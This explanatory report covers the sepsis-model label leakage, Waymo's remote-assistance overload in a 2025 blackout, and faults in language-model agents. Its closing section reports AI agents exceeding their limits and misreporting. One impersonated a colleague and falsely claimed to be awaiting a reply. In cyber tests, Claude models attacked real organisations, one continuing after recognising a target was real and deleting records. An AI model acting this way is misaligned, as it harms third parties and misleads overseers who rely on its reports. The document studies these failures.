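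According to the university's account, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, identified two problems with how Epic had labelled sepsis. Epic had taken its cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

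The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 12:00, the model's score rises at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1:00. An evaluator who counts every score before 1:00 will credit the model with 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer.

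Kamran and colleagues measured how much this choice affects measured performance. Using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, they calculated the first version's performance three times, each time counting only the scores produced before a different point in the stay. The third cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, any of which suggests that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

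| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge, including those after sepsis began | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until clinicians first acted, if that came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than guessing. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria, so changing the cut-off affected most cases.

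All three rows come from one hospital and one model, so shift between hospitals cannot explain the differences between the rows. Altering the cut-off alone changed the AUROC by 0.40, twice the widest gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 result. But the experiment did not reproduce Epic's calculation, so its results do not show how much of that gap came from each cause.

Leakage explains only part of the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. The model also has less data early in a stay: clinicians had entered a median of 22 orders for patients with sepsis when they first acted, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. On that comparison, about 0.09 of the 0.15 drop may reflect a harder task with less data, and the remaining 0.06 the Epic model's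 dependence on what clinicians had done. This division is rough because the models differed in other ways.

The model's performance also varies between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis and the same cut-off. That spread is about as wide as the gap at Michigan, and the outcome definition cannot account for it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of only 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

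Both explanations therefore have support. The design fault is better established for early warning, the purpose that matters, because Kamran and colleagues could vary the cut-off while everything else stayed fixed, and nobody can vary the hospital in that way. The distinction also affects the remedy. If a hospital had retrained the first version on its own patients but kept the billing codes and antibiotics as inputs, it would have dealt with the shift but not the design fault.

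Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and when it starts, but he thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients.

### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of the model, which combines many small decision trees. Each hospital can now train it on its own records. The model now predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ failure together with a suspected infection.

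Independent results for the new version are much better than for the first. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 emergency department evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi, in which the new version had an AUROC of 0.90 and the old one 0.77. The paper's own study covered nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, and the table compares it with the 2026 study of four health systems.

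| | Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Dutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital encounters | 227,091 | 198,494 |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | 60% | 82% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% to 26% | 11% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 1.9 to 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |

The dependence on clinicians has also shrunk. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first acted, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop for Sepsis-3 when they stopped at the first blood culture or antibiotic, but it fell to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. (A second measure, which gives more weight to correct alerts, improved.)

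Differences between hospitals remain. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed one of 37, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 20% of alerts were correct, compared with 13% at Michigan, even though sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth. By the formula above, rarer sepsis makes alerts less accurate if sensitivity and specificity stay constant, as they did in the worked example. MetroHealth's alerts were more accurate because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of its patients without sepsis, compared with 17% of Michigan's. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising infections that patients bring with them than those they develop in hospital, and Michigan treats many complicated cases.

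The good results also exclude some patients whom hospitals still have to treat. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases.

Measured performance also depends on whether the evaluator counts patients or individual predictions. The studies above use each patient's highest score, but staff see a stream of scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the second version has an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The share of correct alerts falls from 14.5% to 4%.

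By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the second version. More than 100 were still using the first.

### Detecting a shift before outcomes are known

A hospital can detect a shift directly by comparing predictions with outcomes, but outcomes arrive late. It can be sure that a flagged patient did not develop sepsis only when the patient leaves, and patients with sepsis in Kamran and colleagues' data had a median stay of 11 days. Until then, the hospital can monitor the model's inputs, scores and alerts, which are available immediately.

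The COVID-19 figures show how monitoring the share of patients with alerts might work. In each of the nine weeks up to and including the week of the first case, 9% or 10% of patients had an alert. The share rose to 11%, 15% and 21% in the next three weeks. A rule to investigate at 12% would have prompted an investigation in the second of those weeks, before the nurses' complaints led Michigan to pause its alerts. However, such a limit is easy to choose with hindsight, and a small hospital's figures would fluctuate more. The number of alerts was a poorer guide at first, because it hardly changed in the first of the three weeks, when there were fewer patients. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* gives two reasons to follow up such a rise: to protect staff from alert fatigue and to find out whether a shift has made the model less accurate.

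Monitoring the inputs cannot answer the second question. Suppose a mild virus replaces a bacterial infection as the usual cause of fever on a ward. Temperatures, pulse rates and the number of alerts could all stay the same while far fewer feverish patients develop sepsis. This would change p(y|x) but not p(x). Inputs can also change without making the model's ranking worse. In 2020, alerts rose sharply although the model apparently ranked patients as well as before. Dario and colleagues argue more generally that unfamiliar inputs are at best a rough proxy for errors, since a model may handle some of them correctly and fail on familiar ones. Monitoring the inputs would also have missed Epic's original design fault, which could do damage without any change in the data.

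A hospital therefore needs outcomes for at least a sample of stays. To detect a fall in the share of correct alerts from 12% to 6%, staff would have to check about 350 flagged stays from before the change and 350 from after it, according to the sample-size formula applied earlier to Claude Code. Michigan had about 22 flagged stays a day during the 2021 validation, so the second group would take about 16 days to collect, plus the wait for patients to go home.

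Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each week of their study and found no drift. But if sepsis becomes rarer and nothing else changes, the AUROC stays the same while the share of correct alerts falls, as in the worked example. To guard against this, they also tracked the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines sensitivity with the share of correct alerts and so depends on how common sepsis is.

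Outcomes can also be misleading, because the measured rate of sepsis depends on its definition. In the same patients, Dutta and colleagues found sepsis in 2.9% of encounters under Sepsis-3, 2.0% under a public-health definition, and 1.2% under one based on Medicare's hospital quality rules. A hospital that switches definitions could see its measured sepsis rate halve even if its patients stayed the same.

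Alerts can also affect the outcome data. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected if clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts them to do both can count as correct even if there was no infection. A patient whom nobody suspects of having an infection never counts as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured in 2026, although sepsis rates did not change after the new version went live. Dutta and colleagues kept alerts from affecting the data by storing the scores without showing them to anyone. A hospital can do this before launch, but hiding the scores is harder to justify once staff depend on the alerts.

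### Missed cases, alarm fatigue and harm

Researchers have mostly measured reliability: missed cases, false alerts and the rise in alerts when COVID-19 arrived. The nurses' reports are direct evidence that the alerts had become a burden.

The links between these results and patient harm are inferences. Staff who see many false alerts may start ignoring alerts, including correct ones, but these studies did not count ignored alerts. False alerts could also lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour's delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. That figure applies to late treatment, which a missed alert may not cause, because a doctor may notice the symptoms and give antibiotics on time.

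Studies of how the alerts affected care have had mixed results. Kamran and colleagues mention one in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used the model. Dutta and colleagues describe another in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts began. They warn that this study identified patients by billing codes, and that staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have found milder cases, which alone would lower the death rate. Wong and colleagues did not study deaths in their 2026 evaluation, so it is still unknown whether the second version saves lives.

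The register needs separate rows for the shift and the design fault, which appear here as columns:

| Column | Sepsis becomes rarer | The first version follows clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Class and point of entry | Environmental threat; surroundings | Design fault; requirements and data |
| Assumption it breaks | Sepsis is as common as when the hospital chose its threshold | A model that agrees with clinicians can warn them early |
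| Trigger | The hospital admits a different mix of patients | A patient develops sepsis before anyone suspects it |
| Error | The score overstates the risk | The score stays low until clinicians order tests or drugs |
| Failure, and any signal of it | A larger share of alerts is false; the number of alerts hardly changes | The alert comes too late or not at all; no signal |
| Consequence for reliability | In the worked example, 6% of alerts are right instead of 12% | At Michigan, no better than guessing before clinicians act |
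| Hazard and consequence for safety | Staff ignore a correct alert; inferred | Late treatment, possibly death; inferred |
| Safeguards, and what could defeat them together | New threshold and chart reviews; a changed definition of sepsis misleads both | Clinicians' own judgement; weaker if they take a low score as reassurance |
| Severity and likelihood | Possibly fatal; measurable from a sample of outcomes | Possibly fatal; no early alert in 80% of cases at Michigan |

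## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to much of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark, changing conditions within hours for hundreds of Waymo robotaxis. The cars had a rule for dark lights that usually worked, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that they could cross. That evening, too many cars sent requests at once.

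### What happened

Fortune (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the power company's customers in the city. The times below come mostly from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. The first is Waymo's (2026) response to the commission's questions, dated 30 January. The second is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed two weeks later jointly with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The mayor's text messages appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle.

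| Time (p.m.) | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo sees no notable problems | Waymo |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 | Requests to remote staff rise far above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
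| 5:28 | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue; one is still on hold at 5:53 | SFMTA |
| 5:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck on Grant Avenue | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service until the next day | Waymo |
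| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of obstructions than at any other time | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself, and in at least 63 cases someone had to fetch it, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. The authority also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it has probably confused stops with cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops were ordinary waits in heavy traffic.

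The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more calls than usual, rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The city thinks its counts are too low because staff had more urgent work than recording obstructions, and it concedes that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the outage.

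The two filings conflict in places. Waymo noticed no problems in the first hours, but one of its cars was in the firefighters' way at 2:20. It knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four.

### How the requests overloaded the staff

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. If a car cannot determine whether it can cross, it sends a request to a remote assistant and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

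The safeguard depends on how many cars ask at the same time. In an invented fleet of 1,000 cars, where each answer takes one minute, the average number of busy staff is

cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per answer / 60.

If each of 1,000 cars requests help once in ten hours and each request takes a minute, the average number of staff busy at once is 1,000 × 0.1 × 1/60, or about 1.7. A team of eight would seem generous. As long as the requests are independent, only about one in 2,800 would arrive when all eight people are busy. If a power cut makes each car request help four times an hour, the average rises to 1,000 × 4 × 1/60, or about 67. Even 67 people could not prevent queues, because requests arrive unevenly. A rule of thumb from call centres is to add the square root of the load, about eight, which gives 75.

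With fewer than 67 people, cars start to pile up, though a waiting car does not ask again, so the queue can't grow forever. Each car in the example drives for 14 minutes between an answer and its next request. If the outage lasts for several hours, the fleet settles at roughly these values:

| Staff | Each car gets an answer every | Standing time per request | Cars standing at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
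| 60 | 16.7 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 160 |
| 20 | 50 minutes | 36 minutes | 720 |
| 8 | 125 minutes | 111 minutes | 888 |

The team of eight that was ample on a normal day leaves almost nine cars in ten standing in the street.

Waymo (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo's accounts of the outage do not include the number of requests or how long an answer usually took, so outsiders can't work out how many assistants Waymo would have needed.

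At a city hearing in March, Waymo said the same surge of requests from its cars had slowed answers on its hotline, the next safeguard. The team that coordinates with emergency responders is part of the remote assistance operation, and Waymo includes it in the 70. Firefighters who needed a car moved were therefore competing, at least in part, with requests from the cars. This is a common-cause failure, because the conditions that left cars in the way also tended to keep the hotline busy.

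According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote assistance treats every car as independent.

Lost mobile connections may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's own accounts mention only the backlog. Adding staff would not solve the problem of lost connections, because staff can't answer requests they don't receive.

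### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on insufficient functions, sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. The outage fits into this scheme as follows:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | One signal fails; the car asks, gets an answer and crosses | The citywide outage, once Waymo had seen it and until it corrected the fault |
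| Unknown | Situations that nobody listed but the cars handle anyway | The citywide outage before 20 December, if nobody had worked out its effect on the staff |

Developers use tests and experience on the road to discover unknown scenarios. They then change the design to handle the unsafe ones safely, or keep the system out of them.

Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge", which would place it among the unknown unsafe scenarios. The city rejects such labels, arguing that everyone knows widespread power cuts and earthquakes will happen. Waymo also had a warning about its hotline from another emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called five times and spent 38 minutes on the calls without effective help, until the mayor sent a text message. Waymo therefore knew that signals fail, that its cars ask for help when this happens, and that its hotline could be hard to reach, but it apparently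 had not examined all of this happening at once across hundreds of cars.

Developers can easily overlook this gap because they usually describe a scenario from the position of one car. At a dark signal, a car's sensors detect the same junction whether it is the only car sending a request or one of 500. In a catalogue based on what one car detects, both cases would be listed under "dark signal" and marked known and safe. To separate them, an analyst has to estimate how many cars each trigger could affect at once, then repeat the multiplication above.

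An audit might not have found the problem either. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had reviewed its remote assistance programme against industry best practices. Such a review would reveal the risk of overload only if those practices include testing with a sudden surge of requests.

This incident belongs in the register as a design fault, even though a power cut is an event in the cars' surroundings. The outage broke Waymo's assumption about how often its cars would request help. Its assumptions about where and when they could drive still held, because it had designed them to cross dark traffic signals.

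### Whether stopping was the safe response

Stopping was probably safer for a robotaxi's passengers, and for anyone crossing in front of it, than entering a dark junction under uncertainty. A passenger named Riva told Fortune (2025) that it was unpleasant for other drivers but "better safe than sorry". It was unsafe for the patient waiting for the ambulance, though the city did not report the consequences of the 40-minute delay.

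In the Cruise case, moving was dangerous because a person was under the car. When a car stops at a dark signal, the main danger of staying there is to people further away, and it grows with the number of stopped cars. One car blocking a lane at a junction until an assistant answers is a minor failure, but hundreds of them can obstruct several ambulance routes at once. An analyst who rates the severity of a single stop will therefore underestimate the severity of many cars stopping at once.

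Where a car stops also matters. A car at the edge of the road is hardly in the way, but some of the cars in San Francisco stopped in the middle of the junction, and other drivers had to swerve round them. Waymo could require a car that has had no answer for two minutes to leave the traffic lane by itself and wait at the edge of the road. This will sometimes be impossible in streets already full of stationary cars, so the time limit has to be short.

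William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, favours dropping the human check and argues that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them cross without it. The 7,000 crossings give this only weak support. Even if none of them ended in a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as about one in 2,300 (three divided by 7,000, the usual upper limit at 95% confidence). Some of the cars also had an assistant's approval, so those crossings don't show how the cars would have managed alone.

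| Column | Entry for the power cut |
|---|---|
| Threat | Many cars ask remote staff for help at once |
| Class and point of entry | Design fault; requirements for the remote staff |
| Assumption it breaks | Cars ask independently of one another |
| Trigger | A power cut darkens signals across a large area |
| Error | Requests wait in a queue while the cars wait for answers |
| Failure, and any signal of it | Cars stand in junctions; requests rise sharply |
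| Consequence for reliability | Long delays, then no service until the next day |
| Hazard and consequence for safety | A blocked ambulance or fire engine; possibly death |
| Safeguards, and what could defeat them together | Remote staff and hotline; one surge overloads both |
| Severity and likelihood | Possibly fatal; rare on any one day, likely over years of service |

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

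By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two changes to reduce the backlog. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there need fewer confirmations, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the invented fleet, a marker that cut requests from four an hour to one would reduce the number of busy staff from 67 to 17. But the marker only helps if somebody sets it in time and the message reaches the cars. Neither change helps with a surge from another cause, such as an earthquake that leaves rubble on the roads.

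At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first. It declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase capacity. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company had also refused to disclose the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the figure three weeks later. The city still wants the place and duration of each stop, because it can't plan emergency routes without them.

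California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since introduced rules that require driverless-car companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and allow local emergency officials to order the cars out of an area electronically (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). A company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid the area, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. The 30-second limit forces companies to staff their hotlines for surges in calls, but an order to leave cannot free a car already stuck in traffic.

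Some experts want regulators to go further. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman calls for proof that companies can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University calls for backup remote staff. The city has asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and for joint exercises to test them.

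### Fireworks and floods in 2026

Three days after the new provisions took effect, Waymo's cars again blocked streets in San Francisco. Dozens got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park, after the Fourth of July fireworks, according to The Machine Record's incident-register entry *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. Waymo blamed the congestion.

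The trouble this time came from crowds rather than dark signals, so it did not test the blackout marker. It does suggest that Waymo had corrected one cause of simultaneous failure without removing the general weakness. In December the cars needed more human attention than was available, and in July some ran low on charge, but both times one event affected many cars at once. Lurie linked the two events in a letter to the state's transportation secretary. "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," he wrote, as KQED reports. City and federal politicians also proposed new rules that month. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) describes a plan for fines, and Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, describes proposed national standards to keep robotaxis out of first responders' way.

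Waymo did better in the floods of 18 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, the company had tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance, and paused the service at about 11 a.m. The entry lists one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that broke down. Taking cars off the road early works whatever the cause of a surge in help requests, because fewer cars can send requests or get in the way. But operators need warning to do this, and they get hours of it before a storm but none before a substation fire or an earthquake.

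## Faulty tools and misconfigured tests for language-model agents

During the power cut, Waymo's cars stood still because the remote staff they depended on answered too slowly. Language-model agents depend on software tools in a similar way. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or editing a file, carries them out with these tools, and uses the results to decide what to do next. In 2026, researchers measured how agents cope when their tools fail. The same year, several AI companies disclosed that agents had broken into real organisations during tests whose environments did not match their descriptions.

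### What an agent depends on

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that assembles the model's input, calls the tools, keeps track of the task and schedules checks. Suppose a travel company's agent has to book a hotel in Lyon for less than €150 a night. Apart from its model, it depends on:

- its instructions, which give the price limit and should state whether it may pay;
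- its tools, such as a hotel search and a payment service;
- its stored state, including its plan, its notes and earlier results;
- the computer environment, meaning the files, accounts, permissions and network connections it can reach.

A language-model agent can fail because of a fault outside the model, even when the model reasons well. For example, an agent booking a hotel will choose the wrong night if its notes say the traveller arrives on the 12th but the airline has since moved the flight to the 13th. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary integrity checks do not catch such errors, because the stored note is intact even though it is out of date.

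### How a tool's failure reaches the agent

A tool's failure is an external fault for the agent, which may or may not fail as a result. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes timing failures, where a result arrives late or never, from content failures, where it arrives but is wrong or unusable.

| What arrives | Example | What the agent may do |
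|---|---|---|
| A late result | The payment service confirms after two minutes, but the agent gave up after one | Pay again |
| Nothing | The hotel search hangs | Wait until its time runs out |
| A malformed result | The price comes as words where the harness expects a number | Crash or skip the hotel |
| An error message | The search reports that it is unavailable | Retry, switch tools or answer from memory |
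| A plausible but wrong result | The search returns last winter's price | Book the room, with no sign of a problem |

Late results are riskier for agents than for conventional software. A conventional program can attach a key to each payment request so that the service recognises and ignores repeats. But according to Wang and colleagues, an agent's model writes the request again each time. The second version may differ from the first, so a key calculated from the first may not match the second.

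Tool faults, like hardware faults, can be transient, permanent or intermittent. Retrying helps if the fault is transient and wastes time if it is permanent, but the first error message often looks the same in all three cases.

An agent is more likely to encounter a tool fault during a long task. If each tool call fails independently 1% of the time (an invented rate), the probability of at least one failure in 30 calls is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

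### Injecting faults into tool calls

Agent benchmarks usually assume that tools work. To find out what happens when they don't, Iannillo and colleagues used fault injection. They wrote a program that sits between the agent and its tools, which communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. For each call, the program:

1. reads the name of the tool and the agent's request;
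2. decides, from a repeatable random sequence, whether to inject a fault and which one;
3. passes the call on and alters or delays the result, or returns an error or nothing at all;
4. records what it did.

To make the mix of faults realistic, the researchers had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public projects that provide tools. In the resulting mix, 71.2% of faults were error messages, 19.1% were wrong or malformed results, and 9.7% were late or missing results. Permanent faults made up 91.3%, intermittent faults 8.0% and transient faults 0.75%.

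The researchers gave 25 tasks to two openly available models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. They tested each model in three agent frameworks and ran every combination three times under each of three conditions: without the injector, with an injector that changed nothing, and with faults. This made 1,350 runs. The second condition showed that the injector itself did not affect the results. Another language model scored the answers out of 10.

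| | Injector without faults | Injector with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Average task score, both models | 8.08 | 3.23 |
| Runs finished by the 20B model | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Runs finished by the 120B model | 96.9% | 91.1% |

The agents nearly always finished their tasks despite the faults, but their answers were much worse. Even among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%. A company that monitors only whether its agents complete their tasks would miss most of the damage.

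The effect varied greatly between tasks. The score fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about computer games, but by only 19% on unit conversions, which a model can do by itself. In one run, an agent did every conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Working from memory is harmless when converting miles to kilometres, but an agent that does the same for a hotel price is inventing the figure.

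### Whether larger models cope better

Iannillo and colleagues conclude that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance". The two models kept almost the same share of their fault-free scores, with an estimated difference of −0.009. But the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.39 to 0.37, which is wide relative to the average share of about 0.40 (3.23 divided by 8.08), so the experiment could easily have missed an advantage for the larger model.

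The larger model's completion rate with faults was also 4.4 percentage points lower. About half of that gap was already there without faults, and chance could explain the rest. The larger model encountered more faults per run (4.6 compared with 3.9), and nearly all its unfinished runs hit the 50-minute time limit. When it finished, its answers scored slightly higher (3.68 compared with 3.26). The data therefore support the narrower claim that a sixfold increase in size gave no measurable protection in these two related models. They don't show whether this holds for other model families or much larger models.

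The choice of framework may matter more. Agents built with LangChain finished 95% to 97% of runs despite the faults, and those built with OpenAI's toolkit finished 88% to 95%. Scores fell more steeply with a third framework, which repeatedly revises its plan, than with LangChain. But agents built with the third framework also met an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain agents, so Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

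### Where errors enter long tasks

An injected fault always starts in a tool, but many real failures start with the agent. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from two public collections, in which several agents worked together on questions or programming tasks. Only eight failures began in a tool interface or an outside system. In 40, an agent had enough information but made a wrong decision, and in 25 it invented a fact or a result. The others began with misread results, garbled handovers between agents or defective task descriptions.

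In the larger collection, the error typically entered 18% of the way through the run and then persisted. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in seven runs. In 60, an agent had received the evidence but either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

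In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent was logged in as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The agent had changed its environment and relied on a false record of whom it had asked, although no tool had failed.

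Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. Wang and colleagues judge that an independent checker that reads the ignored evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, but they did not rerun any agent with one.

They also found a technical fault that others had mistaken for bad reasoning. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's human labellers blamed 21 of the 25 failures on an agent other than the one whose request was rejected.

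That last result is reliable because it came from a scan of the raw text. The other figures are less certain because Claude, rather than a person, classified the runs. Human labellers had marked the decisive mistake in some of the runs, and in 59% of those Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake. In most of the rest, Claude placed it earlier, which is plausible because an agent can write a wrong assumption into its plan long before acting on it.

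### What bug reports can and cannot show

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in the software around the model. It sorts the faults from a sample of 385 bug reports and corrections, drawn from 13,602 in 40 public projects, into 34 types. The largest group, with 155 faults, concerned the underlying infrastructure, and 72 of these involved software libraries or installation. Another 86 faults concerned reasoning and control, 67 concerned context and memory, and 62 concerned tools and outside services.

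The most common root cause, in 101 cases, was a mismatch in data formats, such as a component that returns nothing where the next one needs a pair of values. Changes in outside software libraries caused another 79. Of the 145 developers who reviewed the list of faults, 83.8% said it covered those they had encountered, though some said it left out coordination problems between agents.

In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) studied faults in servers that provide tools to agents. They sorted 833 faults from 473 projects into 27 subcategories. The 55 developers they surveyed had encountered 20 of these on average. In one recurring fault, a tool accepts a setting and then ignores it. If a hotel search ignores the price limit, its results look normal but can include hotels above that limit.

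The methods answer different questions:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | How much a chosen fault changes the result, compared with a fault-free run | How often the fault occurs; faults nobody thought to inject |
| Study of failed runs | Where an error began and which evidence the agents ignored | How often agents recover, since successful runs are left out |
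| Bug reports | What breaks in real projects and how developers repaired it | Faults that nobody noticed, could reproduce or thought worth reporting |

The two 2026 samples of agent failures probably look so different because bug reports favour faults that developers can fix in code. A developer can correct a library conflict and close the report, but often has no code to correct when a model makes a poor decision. Bug reports also favour faults that occur every time. Because Iannillo and colleagues based their mix on such reports, only nine of the 1,905 faults they injected were transient or intermittent. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about the brief outages that an agent may meet most often in use.

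None of these studies can show much about harm. In 92 of the runs Wang and colleagues examined, the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system.

### Cyber tests that were open to the internet

In 2026, agents changed outside systems during safety tests. Before releasing a model, developers test how well it could carry out cyberattacks. One such test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find hidden information on another machine. Developers remove some of the usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability, so the test's safety depends on keeping the model in a closed network.

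On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that some of these networks were not closed. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a later assessment.

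| Model | Consequences for real organisations | What the model did about signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target; obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data, and deleted records | Recognised the company as real and continued |
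| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran; entered a security company's systems | Repeatedly described the internet as simulated |
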